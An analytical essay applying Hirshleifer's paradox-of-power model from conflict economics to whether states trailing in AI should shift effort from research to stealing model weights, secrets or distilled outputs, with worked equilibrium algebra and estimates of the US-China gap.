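# The paradox of power and whether states trailing in AI should steal the technology

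## The question, and the argument for stealing

The paradox of power is a result in the economics of conflict, which studies what rivals spend on taking from each other and on guarding what they have. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position in a struggle with a richer or larger rival. This is a paradox because we would expect the rich side to win, grow richer, and win more the next time. Hirshleifer's explanation is that the side that starts out poorer has good reason to fight harder, meaning that it puts a larger fraction of its resources into the fight. A side that commits 6 of its 10 units fights harder than a side that commits 30 of its 100, even though its rival spends five times as much.

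Hirshleifer thought this explained, among other things, why politics so often moves income from the rich to the poor. But when an advantage in fighting effort translates strongly enough into an advantage in winnings, the richer side pulls further ahead. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008), a later chapter in a handbook of experimental economics, repeats this exception.

A country that is behind in AI could count as the poorer side in Hirshleifer's argument. Here, the leading state is the one with the most advanced AI, and a trailing state is any state behind it. If his reasoning carries over, a trailing state might do better to move money and people from its own laboratories into stealing from the leader's. Most of the available figures compare China with the United States, but any country can lead or trail, and leading states spy too.

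### Producing and taking

Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to appropriating goods that others have produced. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) open *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, their study of conflict in economics, with this line. For most of the following century, economists modelled production and left out appropriation. Skaperdas and Vaidya credit the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo with probably the first model of a whole economy that included conflict, in 1954. Haavelmo wanted to explain economic development, but hardly anyone took up the idea. A steady literature began only around 1990, led by Hirshleifer. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, by Stergios Skaperdas, followed in 1992 and examined how parties behave when nobody enforces ownership.

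In the terms that came out of this work, production is effort that creates new output, which for a state's AI programme means its own research and development. Appropriation is effort to take what others have produced or to protect one's own output from being taken, so the term covers the leading state's security staff as well as the trailing state's spies. Skaperdas and Vaidya distinguish conflict by how the two sides' efforts combine. Two researchers on one project add to each other's work, whereas an intelligence service and the security team it faces work against each other, so part of each side's effort only offsets the other's.

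### What a trailing state lacks, and what it could take

A state can trail in computing power, talent, algorithms or finished models, and a state that trails in one does not always trail in the others. Computing power is the easiest to count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks where AI chips end up, found that 72% of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

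Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the constraint on Chinese laboratories to both limited capital and US export controls on advanced chips. It compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

Talent means the researchers and engineers who know how to train large models. Algorithms are the methods they use, which determine how much a laboratory gets out of a given stock of chips. Both are hard to observe from outside. Finished models combine all the other inputs, and outsiders can test them, at least after release, so most estimates of who is ahead are based on models.

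Espionage cannot directly supply data centres, which are what China most visibly lacks, but it can supply model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a finished AI model. Whoever holds them can run the model without having paid to train it, though running it still takes chips. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models, including which expensive mistakes to avoid. Some of this knowledge is recorded in code and internal documents, and some is only in people's heads, so it can be hard to distinguish stealing it from hiring someone who knows it.

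A third target is a model's outputs, the answers it gives users. Collecting them requires no break-in. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes.

Sources disagree about how much anyone has gained that way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models published in November, concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". 佘 (2026) takes the opposing view in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese-language article for the news site ifeng. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has attributed the jump in its K3 model to original work on architecture. 佘 lists several innovations, including a new optimiser and a new form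 of attention, and argues that they clearly did not come from distillation. Moonshot then released an improved model, K3.1 Pro, in October, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. 佘 treats this as a direct counterexample to the charge. The counterexample is weaker than it looks, since Moonshot could have collected what it needed beforehand or got past the defences. The committee is not a neutral judge either, as its report recommends penalties and has a classified annex that outsiders cannot check.

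### The size of the gap

The newest general measurement, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. For each major open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the top closed-model score had since risen to 368.

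The same comparison gave only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. The difference is the 29 days that passed in between, because this kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Most of the flagship open models that Raschka lists were two to six months behind at launch.

The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which puts it six to seven months behind. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

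Other estimates of the lag depend heavily on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on the institute's own cybersecurity evaluations, gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, which may account for part of that difference.

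The gap between published models is only a proxy for the gap between states. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the real American lead is longer than the published one, and if they hold back less, it is shorter. In open-weight models, however, the United States trails China by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier when Kimi was 93 days behind.

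Direct comparisons of the two countries do not agree much better. Brookings puts China's top models behind "by several months or more". Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence judged that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. US government testers at CAISI found GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cybersecurity. On that evidence, the Chinese model trailed less in cybersecurity than overall, the reverse of what Epoch AI's figures suggest. Nearly all the numerical estimates of the gap fall between three and ten months.

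### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI, the case for stealing runs like this:

1. The trailing state has fewer resources than the leading state, or it gets less out of its own research.
2. More effort at theft brings the trailing state more technology.
3. The leading state, although richer, cannot simply shut theft out.
4. The trailing state can use what it steals, and the stolen technology keeps its value for long enough.
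5. The gain exceeds the costs that come from defences, detection and retaliation.

Therefore the trailing state should move resources from research to theft until the last unit spent earns the same in both uses.

The "or" in the opening premise joins two different conditions. Hirshleifer's paradox concerns a side that has less to spend, while a related result concerns a side that uses its resources less efficiently. *Production Conflict Models* describes it as typical that an agent with low productive efficiency may put a larger fraction of its resources into fighting, since it gives up little output by moving them away from production. A small budget, however, does not make research a poor investment. A poor state may have excellent projects that it cannot fund, so its next dollar of research could earn more than the leader's. A poor but efficient state leans towards theft because there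 is so much to take.

Whether more effort yields more stolen technology, and whether defenders can stop the theft, both depend on how each side's spending turns into results. In the simplest formula that Skaperdas and Vaidya use, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so thieves outspent nine to one would still succeed one time in ten. This formula assumes that no defence is perfect against a thief who keeps trying. Skaperdas and Vaidya also give a version in which one side has a built-in advantage, as an army does with favourable geography. A leading state with a large enough advantage could push the thieves' odds far lower without outspending them. The returns from espionage are probably more uneven than either version implies. Years of effort may bring in nothing, and then one recruit may bring in a great deal, so more effort yields more technology only on average,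 at best.

The figures on the gap give a rough idea of how long stolen technology stays valuable. If a state had stolen the weights of the best publicly available closed model in early December 2026, it would have gained about three months over what it could download for free, by Raschka's measure. Stealing an unreleased model might gain it more time, and so might stealing the methods behind that model, which a laboratory can reuse in its next one.

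Distillation, the one kind of taking that needs no break-in, already brings the consequences described in the last premise. The ifeng article mentions action against it by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, and a first public report from OpenAI on its own countermeasures. The House committee wants to go further and "impose costs on illicit extraction". Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation and export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, whose models may fall up to nine months behind. Retaliation on that scale could widen the gap that the taking was meant to close.

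The conclusion has an exact form. Let the trailing state have a budget R, of which it spends x on research and y on theft, so that x + y = R. Write P(x) for the value of what its research produces, T(y) for the value of what it steals, and C(y) for the cost of being resisted, caught and punished. If each further unit of spending brings less than the one before, and the state does some of both, the best split satisfies

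P′(x) = T′(y) − C′(y),

where the prime marks stand for the effect of one more unit. With invented numbers: if the last $100 million of research shortens the lag by one week, and the same money in espionage would shorten it by three weeks after allowing for the costs, the state gains by moving the money. As it moves more, it cuts into better research projects and turns to harder targets, until the two returns meet. If the first unit of theft already earns less than the last unit of research, the right amount of theft is zero.

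Most large states already spy and may be at or past the point of balance, so a government could accept all five premises and still have no reason to change anything. A shift toward theft is justified only if the next unit of theft yields more value than the research it displaces. The equation also treats research and theft as separate sources of value. If a state needs good researchers of its own to understand what it steals, cutting research lowers T as well as P, which weakens the case for moving resources.

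In the conclusion, "should" means that stealing would be rational policy. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that conflict follows directly from self-interest, which economists assume as a matter of method when they work out what each party will do. That assumption can support the conclusion that theft would benefit the trailing state, but not that it would be lawful or right. Stealing trade secrets is a crime in many countries, and a government that accepted every premise could still refuse on legal or moral grounds. The leading state can use the same calculation to decide how much to spend on defence, since it does not know how hard its rivals will try to steal.

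## How the model divides effort between producing and taking

The condition for the best split between research and theft takes the return on theft as given. In practice, that return depends on how much the leading state spends on guarding its work, which depends on the threat it faces. Hirshleifer's 1991 model solves for both sides' choices at once. It can be solved by hand, and when the two sides are equally productive, it gives the exact amount each spends on taking.

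### The parts of the model

Each side starts with a fixed budget R, which stands for money, people and whatever else it can direct. It splits this budget between productive effort E and appropriation effort F:

R₁ = E₁ + F₁

R₂ = E₂ + F₂

Let side 1 be the leading state and side 2 the trailing state, and let E be the effort each puts into research. In Hirshleifer's model, a single kind of effort, F, covers both theft and protection. This is a simplification, since spies are not much use as security staff. Wittenberg, in *To Prey or Not to Prey?* (2008), notes that some economists separate attack from defence, which introduces interesting differences between the sides but complicates the analysis.

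The two productive efforts combine into a total output I. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power: An implementation in R Markdown*, writes Hirshleifer's full formula as

I = A(E₁^(1/s) + E₂^(1/s))^s

where A is overall productivity and s is the degree to which the two sides' work complements each other, as it does between close trading partners. Setting both to 1 gives the simplest case, I = E₁ + E₂, in which a unit of research by either side adds one unit of output.

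All of this output goes into a common pool that either side can capture. That suits grain or cattle better than it suits knowledge, which a thief can copy without taking it away from its owner. Side 1's share of the pool depends on how the two appropriation efforts compare:

p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

Side 2 gets the rest, p₂ = 1 − p₁. Side 1's income is its share of the pool, p₁(E₁ + E₂), and side 2's is p₂(E₁ + E₂). Two states pooling their research is a rather artificial idea, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, give a more natural reading of the same formula. On their reading, p₁ is both the fraction of its own output that side 1 defends and the fraction of side 2's output that it seizes.

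Both sides choose their split at the same time, and each cares only about its own income. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* quotes a passage in which Hirshleifer has the parties settle on a steady strategy somewhere between all-out struggle and accommodation, so he did not have in mind a choice between war and peace. Espionage between states that also trade and negotiate fits that description fairly well.

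### How effort turns into shares

The formula for p₁ is a contest success function, a rule that turns the two sides' appropriation efforts into their shares of the prize or their chances of winning it. The economist Gordon Tullock used this version to study rent-seeking, the effort people spend on winning favours instead of creating anything. The prize in Tullock's contests has a fixed size, but in Hirshleifer's model it is whatever the two sides have produced, so every unit of effort that goes into the contest makes the prize smaller.

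The exponent m, the decisiveness of the contest, sets how strongly an advantage in effort turns into a larger share of the pool. If the leading state spends twice as much on appropriation as the trailing state, it gets about 59% of the pool when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1, and 89% when m is 3. When m is close to zero, both sides get about half whatever they spend. As m grows without limit, the bigger spender takes everything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that this extreme case matches a classic set of equations for military combat, in which the larger force is certain to win.

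Each state's share of output depends only on the ratio of the two states' efforts. If both double their spending on spies and guards, the shares stay the same but there is less output to divide.

Decisiveness also affects how quickly the returns to effort fall off. If m is 1 or less, each additional unit of effort raises a side's share by less than the unit before. If m is above 1, the returns rise at first, and at m = 3 they rise until a side reaches about 79% of its rival's effort. A small increase from a low level may therefore achieve very little even though a large one would achieve a lot. That makes it harder to find a pair of efforts that neither side wants to change. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that economists typically assume m is at most 1 so that such a pair exists.

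The term p₁ can be read as either a share of the pool or the chance of winning all of it, and the two are equivalent for a side that cares only about its average result. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a way to derive the formula from a contest in which each side's effort is multiplied by a random number and the side with the larger product wins. Random numbers from one standard distribution give exactly the formula with m = 1, and less randomness gives a higher m. A low m therefore suits contests in which luck matters a lot. Espionage is probably one of them, because its returns are uneven.

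Nobody can say with much confidence what value of m fits the theft of AI technology, since Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions when they wrote in 2006. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes the version with m = 1 as particularly well suited to modelling investment in cybersecurity, where partial success is possible and each additional unit of spending helps a little less. That judgement is about the general shape of the curve and doesn't settle the value of m for AI theft.

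### What each side chooses

Suppose that the leading state moves one more unit of its budget from research to appropriation. Its share of the pool rises by about m p₁p₂ / F₁. The pool also shrinks by one unit, but the leading state would have received only the fraction p₁ of that unit, so the rest of the loss falls on its rival. It goes on moving resources until the gain from a bigger share equals its own part of the loss:

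(m p₁p₂ / F₁) × (E₁ + E₂) = p₁

This is the first-order condition for side 1. Dividing both sides by p₁ and rearranging gives the following, with a matching result for side 2:

F₁ = m p₂(E₁ + E₂)

F₂ = m p₁(E₁ + E₂)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one gives F₁/F₂ = p₂/p₁, and the contest success function makes p₂/p₁ equal to (F₂/F₁)ᵐ. If F₁ were larger than F₂, F₁/F₂ would be above 1 and (F₂/F₁)ᵐ would be below 1, so they could not be equal. The same contradiction arises if F₂ is larger. The two sides must therefore devote the same amount to appropriation, however unequal their resources are, and each gets half the pool.

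The amount follows quickly. Write R̄ for the average of the two budgets and F for what each side spends on appropriation. The pool is then 2R̄ − 2F, and putting p₁ = p₂ = ½ into the condition gives F = m(R̄ − F), so that

F = R̄ × m/(m + 1)

Income of each side = R̄/(m + 1)

Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the same solution. It holds as long as the poorer side's budget is large enough to cover F.

Economists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium, or a Cournot equilibrium in models like this one. Each side takes the other's choice as given, and neither could do better by changing only its own. With m = 1 and budgets that add up to 150, if the trailing state spends F₂ on appropriation, the leading state's best reply is to spend √(150F₂) − F₂. The leader should spend 28.7 if the trailing state spends 10, 36.2 if it spends 25, and 37.5 if it spends 37.5. If the trailing state spends 50,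 the leader's best reply falls slightly, to 36.6.

The best reply is thus highest at the equilibrium, where the two sides' reply curves cross. Wittenberg proved this for the model in general, so the equilibrium is the least cooperative point on either side's curve. A leading state also gains nothing by announcing its security budget first, because near the peak a somewhat larger or smaller effort by the leader hardly changes what the trailing state wants to do. Wittenberg reports that Hirshleifer was surprised that letting one side move first did not alter the solution.

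### Why the poorer side puts in a larger share

If the leading state has a budget of 100, the trailing state has 50, and m = 1, each spends 37.5 on appropriation, half the average budget of 75. This is 37.5% of the leading state's budget and 75% of the trailing state's. The leading state has 62.5 left for research and the trailing state has 12.5, which makes a pool of 75, and each ends with 37.5. On Garfinkel and Skaperdas's reading, the trailing state keeps half of its own output (6.25) and captures half of the leader's (31.25), so five-sixths of its income comes from the leader's research.

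Suppose the trailing state matched the leader's effort share and put 37.5% of its budget, or 18.75, into appropriation. It would get a third of a pool of 93.75, or 31.25. One more unit of research would then bring it only a third of a unit, because it keeps only a third of what it adds to the pool, while one more unit of appropriation would bring it about 1.11 units. It therefore gains by moving resources from research to appropriation until both bring in the same amount. That happens when it spends 37.5 on appropriation, where one more unit brings in half a unit in either use. Spending more than that would leave it with less. If it spent its whole budget of 50 on appropriation, it would end with 35.7.

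The leading state faces the same calculation. When both sides spend 37.5 on appropriation, an additional unit improves either side's share by the same amount, and the share applies to the same pool. Either side loses half a unit for each unit of research it gives up. Budget size doesn't affect these gains and losses, so both sides stop at the same amount, which is a larger fraction of the smaller budget. Hirshleifer describes poorer sides as fighting harder, and in the model this doesn't require the trailing state to be courageous or desperate.

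Caruso also considers a poorer side that spends almost nothing on appropriation. Its output is badly protected and its rival takes nearly all of it, so its return on production is close to zero, while its return on appropriation is still positive.

Now let the leading state's budget grow to 120 while the trailing state's stays at 50. The average rises to 85 and each side spends 42.5 on appropriation. For the trailing state this is 85% of its budget, up from 75%, and its research falls from 12.5 to 7.5. The trailing state has become no worse at research, and its budget has not changed. It moves 5 units out of research because the pool now contains more of the leader's work and because the leader is guarding that work harder. This is the precise sense in which falling behind shifts resources toward taking. The trailing state's effort share is

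F₂/R₂ = [m/(2(m + 1))] × (1 + R₁/R₂)

so it rises in a straight line with the ratio of the budgets until it reaches 100%. Hirshleifer relied on simulations with particular numbers for many of his results. Wittenberg's general solutions confirm that greater inequality pushes the richer side toward production and the poorer side toward taking, including when the two sides differ in productivity or in skill at taking.

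A state that falls behind because its own budget shrinks can devote a larger share of that budget to taking while spending less on it. If the leader's budget stays at 100 and the trailing state's drops from 50 to 40, the average falls from 75 to 70, and the amount each side spends on taking falls from 37.5 to 35. The trailing state's effort share, however, rises from 75% to 87.5%. A security team could therefore count fewer break-ins even as its rival devoted more of its resources to theft. Because the paradox of power concerns the share, the number of thefts is not direct evidence about it.

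Since the model's solution depends only on the average budget, the trailing state gains as much from growth in the leader's budget as from growth in its own. When the leader's budget went from 100 to 120, the trailing state's income rose from 37.5 to 42.5. It would have risen by as much if the leader's budget had stayed at 100 and the trailing state's had gone from 50 to 70. This happens because the common pool gives a state no better claim to its own research than to anyone else's. Hardly any government would be indifferent between these two outcomes, so we should be cautious about applying the model to AI.

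### Equal incomes, and incomes that are only closer

Hirshleifer distinguished two forms of the paradox. In the strong form, both sides end with equal incomes despite starting with different budgets. In the weak form, the richer side still ends with more, but incomes are less unequal than the budgets were. Caruso writes the strong form as I₁/I₂ = 1 and the weak form as 1 < I₁/I₂ < R₁/R₂, where I is each side's income and R is its starting budget.

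When the two sides are equally productive, the strong form holds as long as neither spends its whole budget on appropriation. At m = 1, this requires the leading state's budget to be less than three times the trailing state's. If the budgets are 100 and 20, the trailing state spends all 20 on appropriation and ends with an income of about 29, while the leader ends with about 42. Only the weak form holds in this case, because the leader has five times the trailing state's budget but less than one and a half times its income.

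Exact equality depends on output being the simple sum of the two sides' research. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the result does not necessarily extend to cases where each side's contribution has diminishing returns. Research often has diminishing returns, since laboratories tend to pursue their most promising ideas first. A real state can therefore more reasonably hope for the weak form of the paradox than for exact equality.

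Hirshleifer's historical examples are also less exact than the algebra. He mentioned smaller nations that fought much larger ones to a standstill, as in Vietnam, and poor nomadic tribes that preyed on rich cities. A standstill shows that the poorer side did better than its resources would suggest, but not that it ended up better off than it would have been without the war.

### A narrower gap and an absolute gain

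In a peace where both states put everything into research and keep what they make, budgets of 100 and 50 would leave the leading state with 100 and the trailing state with 50. In the conflict, each ends up with 37.5. The gap closes completely, but the trailing state has 12.5 less than it would have had in peace, and the leader has 62.5 less. Together they have 75, half of what they could have produced.

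Wittenberg shows that this loss is the fraction m/(m + 1) of potential output however unequal the sides are, as long as neither exhausts its budget. Two states with 75 each would also spend 37.5 each on appropriation and end with 37.5 each. Each would receive exactly as much as it had produced, so neither would gain at the other's expense, but they would have wasted half of their resources on efforts that cancelled out.

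For the trailing state to come out ahead of peace, its income in the conflict has to exceed its whole budget:

R̄/(m + 1) > R₂

Writing out the average and rearranging gives

R₁/R₂ > 2m + 1

The trailing state gains in absolute terms only if half of what remains after the waste is worth more than everything it could have made by itself. This requires the leader's budget to be more than 2m + 1 times the trailing state's. Under Garfinkel and Skaperdas's condition, the trailing state's budget lasts only while R₁/R₂ is below (m + 2)/m. At m = 1 both limits equal three, so the trailing state cannot gain without exhausting its budget. It can gain with some of its budget left only if m is less than 1, because only then is the second limit higher than the first.

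At m = 0.5 the limits are 2 and 5, which leaves room for the trailing state to gain. Budgets of 100 and 25 have a ratio of 4, which falls between these limits. The average budget is 62.5, each side spends about 20.8 on appropriation, and each ends with about 41.7. Compared with peace, the trailing state gains 16.7 and the leading state loses 58.3. The less decisive contest helps the trailing state because both sides spend less on appropriation, so there is more to divide, and the trailing state still gets half.

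| Budgets | m | Appropriation by each side | Trailing state's effort share | Income of each side | Trailing state's income in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 1 | 37.5 | 75% | 37.5 | 50 |
| 120 and 50 | 1 | 42.5 | 85% | 42.5 | 50 |
| 100 and 25 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 83% | 41.7 | 25 |

Whether a narrower gap is worth having depends on what a government wants from AI. One that sees AI mainly as a military competition may prefer an income of 37.5 for each side to 50 for itself and 100 for its rival. For one that wants better medicine and higher productivity, the same change is a loss of a quarter of its income. Each state in Hirshleifer's model tries only to maximize its own income, and the gap closes as a side effect. The paradox alone therefore does not show that stealing benefits the trailing state, unless that state values parity for its own sake.

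### Why restraint does not pay in the model

With budgets of 100 and 50, both states would be better off in peace, but each controls only its own effort, and the trailing state would lose by cutting back alone. If it cut its appropriation from 37.5 to 10 and the leader changed nothing, its income would fall from 37.5 to about 21.6. If the leader then reduced its own appropriation to 28.7, its best reply, the trailing state would end with an income of 28.7 and the leader with 82.5. The leader would do just as badly if it made the same cut alone.

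Complete restraint is even worse because, as Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989, when shares depend on the ratio of efforts, a side that makes no effort loses everything to a rival that makes any. The formula is undefined when both efforts are zero, so economists usually assign each side half. But either side could then raise its share from 50% to 100% with the smallest possible effort, so neither would stay at zero.

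Wittenberg suggests treating the model as a continuous form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In the continuous form, a player can choose any degree of cooperation. This fits budgets of 100 and 50 well, but not budgets of 100 and 25 with m = 0.5. There the trailing state gets 41.7 from conflict and only 25 from peace, so it would turn down a treaty even if it trusted the leader completely. The leader could still buy its agreement, because any payment between 16.7 and 58.3 would leave both sides better off than fighting.

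Such a bargain needs someone to enforce it, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that sovereign states have no higher authority. Wittenberg proposes repetition as a way around this. Both sides could cooperate fully until one cheats, then return to conflict for good. But this threat deters only a side that prefers peace, and the trailing state in the second example prefers peace only if the leader keeps paying it. Each side also has to notice when the other cheats, which spies try hard to prevent.

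Hirshleifer himself thought that the ratio formula exaggerated the cost of restraint, and called its inability to produce peace a "crucial flaw". He proposed an alternative in which shares depend on the difference between the efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

Here k plays the role that m plays in the ratio formula. With k = 0.04, a side that spends nothing against a rival that spends 37.5 still keeps about 18% of the prize. Two-sided peace, in which neither side spends anything, can also last. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, with a fixed prize of 100 and k = 0.04, neither side gains by being the first to spend.

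He expected the ratio formula to fit contests with full information and nowhere to hide, and the difference formula to fit contests with refuges, poor information and victors who tire or lose focus. Competition over AI secrets looks more like the second type, because neither state knows exactly what the other has and unwritten know-how is a kind of refuge. A trailing state that gave up appropriation would lose some of its work to others, but surely not all.

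Some appropriation effort is hard to avoid under either formula if others are willing to steal. Hirshleifer writes in *The Dark Side of the Force*, the collection that reprints the 1991 article, that in a world with aggressors even peaceful decision-makers have to balance production against conflict. That is a reason to guard one's own laboratories, but F in the model also includes breaking into other people's. A real trailing state could stop stealing and keep its guards. The model cannot be used to estimate how much the state would lose by doing so, because F combines theft and defence, and reducing one reduces the other by the same amount.

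## What the result depends on: decisiveness, inequality, productivity and skill

With budgets of 100 and 50, the two states ended with equal incomes because the trailing state could match the 37.5 units the leader put into appropriation. A state with a much smaller budget could not do this. The outcome also changes if a given advantage in effort has a larger effect, or if one side is better at research or appropriation. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones the paradox depends on.

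### When the trailing state has nothing left to add

Each side wants to spend R̄ × m/(m + 1) on appropriation. The trailing state can afford that only while

R₁/R₂ < (m + 2)/m

At m = 1, the trailing state can match the leader's spending on appropriation only if the leader's budget is at most three times its own. Suppose the leader has a budget of 100 and the trailing state has 10. Matching the leader would take half the average budget of 55, or 27.5. The trailing state therefore spends all 10 on appropriation, does no research, and would spend more if it could.

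The leader no longer needs to spend 27.5 either. Its first-order condition still holds, but the trailing state's effort is now stuck at R₂ and only the leader produces anything:

F₁ = m p₂(R₁ − F₁)

Since p₂(R₁ − F₁) is the trailing state's income, that income always equals F₁/m. At m = 1 the trailing state therefore ends with exactly as much as the leader spends on appropriation, which is

F₁ = √(R₂² + R₁R₂) − R₂

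For budgets of 100 and 10, this comes to 23.2. The leader puts the other 76.8 into research and keeps about 70% of the output, or 53.7, and the trailing state gets 23.2. A ten-to-one gap in budgets becomes a 2.3-to-one gap in incomes, so the strong form fails and the weak form holds. The trailing state also ends with more than twice what it could have made by itself. At m = 1, every trailing state beyond the three-to-one limit ends with more than its own budget. The income gap grows much more slowly than the budget gap. When budgets are 100 to one, incomes are about nine to one.

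While both states have budget to spare, the trailing state gains as much from a unit added to the leader's budget as from a unit added to its own. This odd feature of the model also disappears once the trailing state exhausts its budget. With budgets of 100 and 10, an additional unit is worth about 0.8 to the trailing state if added to its own budget, and only about 0.15 if added to the leader's. A government in this position would care much more about its own growth than about the leader's, as real governments do.

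The two states also waste less. They spend 33.2 of their combined 110, or 30%, on appropriation, compared with half when the budgets were 100 and 50. Wittenberg shows that this holds generally. Waste is greatest between fairly evenly matched sides and shrinks once one of them is too poor to do much damage. A small increase in the exhausted side's budget lowers total output, because that side spends all of it on appropriation. If the trailing state's budget rises from 10 to 11, its income rises to 23.9, but total output falls from 76.8 to 76.1.

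A model of war without production leads to the same threshold. *Peace agreements without commitment* (Beviá and Corchón, 2009) has two countries choose how much of their wealth to put into a war whose winner takes whatever is left. When neither can recover what it spent and the odds are proportional to effort, the arithmetic is the same as in Hirshleifer's model at m = 1. With equal military skill and proportional odds, only the poorer country ever has a reason to attack, and only when it would commit all its wealth and the richer country would not. The richer country can often prevent the attack by handing over some of its wealth first, even if nobody can enforce a treaty, because the transfer leaves less to take and gives the poorer country more to lose. But when inequality is very large, no transfer is enough.

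The limit is different when the prize comes from outside. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* describe two nations that dispute a resource of fixed value, again with m = 1. Each wants to spend a quarter of the prize's value. If the poorer nation has at least that much, the two earn equal rewards, however rich its rival is. If neither has that much, both spend all they have and their rewards are proportional to their budgets, so the paradox disappears.

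Either version could fit AI. A government that wants one particular unreleased model would compare its intelligence budget with that model's value, and even a fairly small state might have enough. If both governments believe advanced AI is worth many times anything they could spend, the richer side stays ahead in proportion.

The common-pool version fits the facts poorly. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China. Computing power is only part of a state's budget, but if the overall ratio were similar, the model would predict at m = 1 that China does no AI research. Chinese companies do a great deal of it. For a trailing state to put a tenth of its budget into appropriation at this ratio, m would have to be about 0.025. At that value, a state that spent twice as much as its rival would raise its share only from 50% to 50.4%.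 More plausibly, most of what a leading state produces cannot be captured.

### When an advantage in effort counts for more

The leader gains more from its extra spending when the contest is more decisive. With budgets of 105 and 10, the trailing state spends its whole budget at every value of m in the following table. In peace, the trailing state would have an income of 10.

| m | Leader's appropriation | Leader's income | Trailing state's income | Ratio of incomes |
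|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9 | 57.2 | 23.9 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 24.0 | 69.0 | 12.0 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 75.9 | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 5.0 | 16.0 |

At m = 4 the leader spends 20, twice the trailing state's 10, and so gets 2⁴, or 16, times as much of the output. The output is 85, so the incomes are 80 and 5. The budgets started at 10.5 to one, so even the weak form of the paradox has failed. Both states have less than they would have had in peace, when the leader would have had 105 and the trailing state 10. The trailing state has fallen further behind in the ratio of incomes, which is what the paradox of power concerns, although the absolute gap has shrunk from 95 to 75.

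Durham and colleagues describe the exception only as decisiveness that is "sufficiently high". When the two sides are equally productive and equally skilled, and output is the simple sum of their research, the threshold is exactly 3. To see why, let x be the leader's appropriation divided by the trailing state's whole budget. The ratio of incomes is then xᵐ, and rearranging the leader's condition gives the ratio of budgets that leads to it:

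R₁/R₂ = x(xᵐ + m + 1)/m

Incomes are less unequal than budgets whenever xᵐ is smaller than the right-hand side, which simplifies to

xᵐ − m xᵐ⁻¹ + m + 1 > 0

For an exhausted trailing state, x is at least 1, and the inequality always holds if m is 1 or less. For higher m, the left-hand side is lowest at x = m − 1, where it equals m + 1 − (m − 1)ᵐ⁻¹. This minimum is positive for m below 3, zero at m = 3 and negative above 3. At m = 3 and x = 2, the leader spends twice the trailing state's budget, and budgets of eight to one produce incomes of eight to one. With m = 3, the gap still narrows at every other ratio of unequal budgets.

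Above m = 3, the gap widens only over a middle range of ratios, from about 2.8:1 to 63:1 at m = 3.5 and from 2.2:1 to 235:1 at m = 4. Below that range, the trailing state can still resist enough to keep the gap from widening. Above it, the leader already has nearly all the output, so it has little reason to raise its spending on appropriation in proportion to its budget.

By the same algebra, an exhausted trailing state does better than it would in peace when its income, F₁/m, exceeds R₂, which requires x to exceed m. For m of 1 or more, this means a budget ratio above mᵐ + m + 1.

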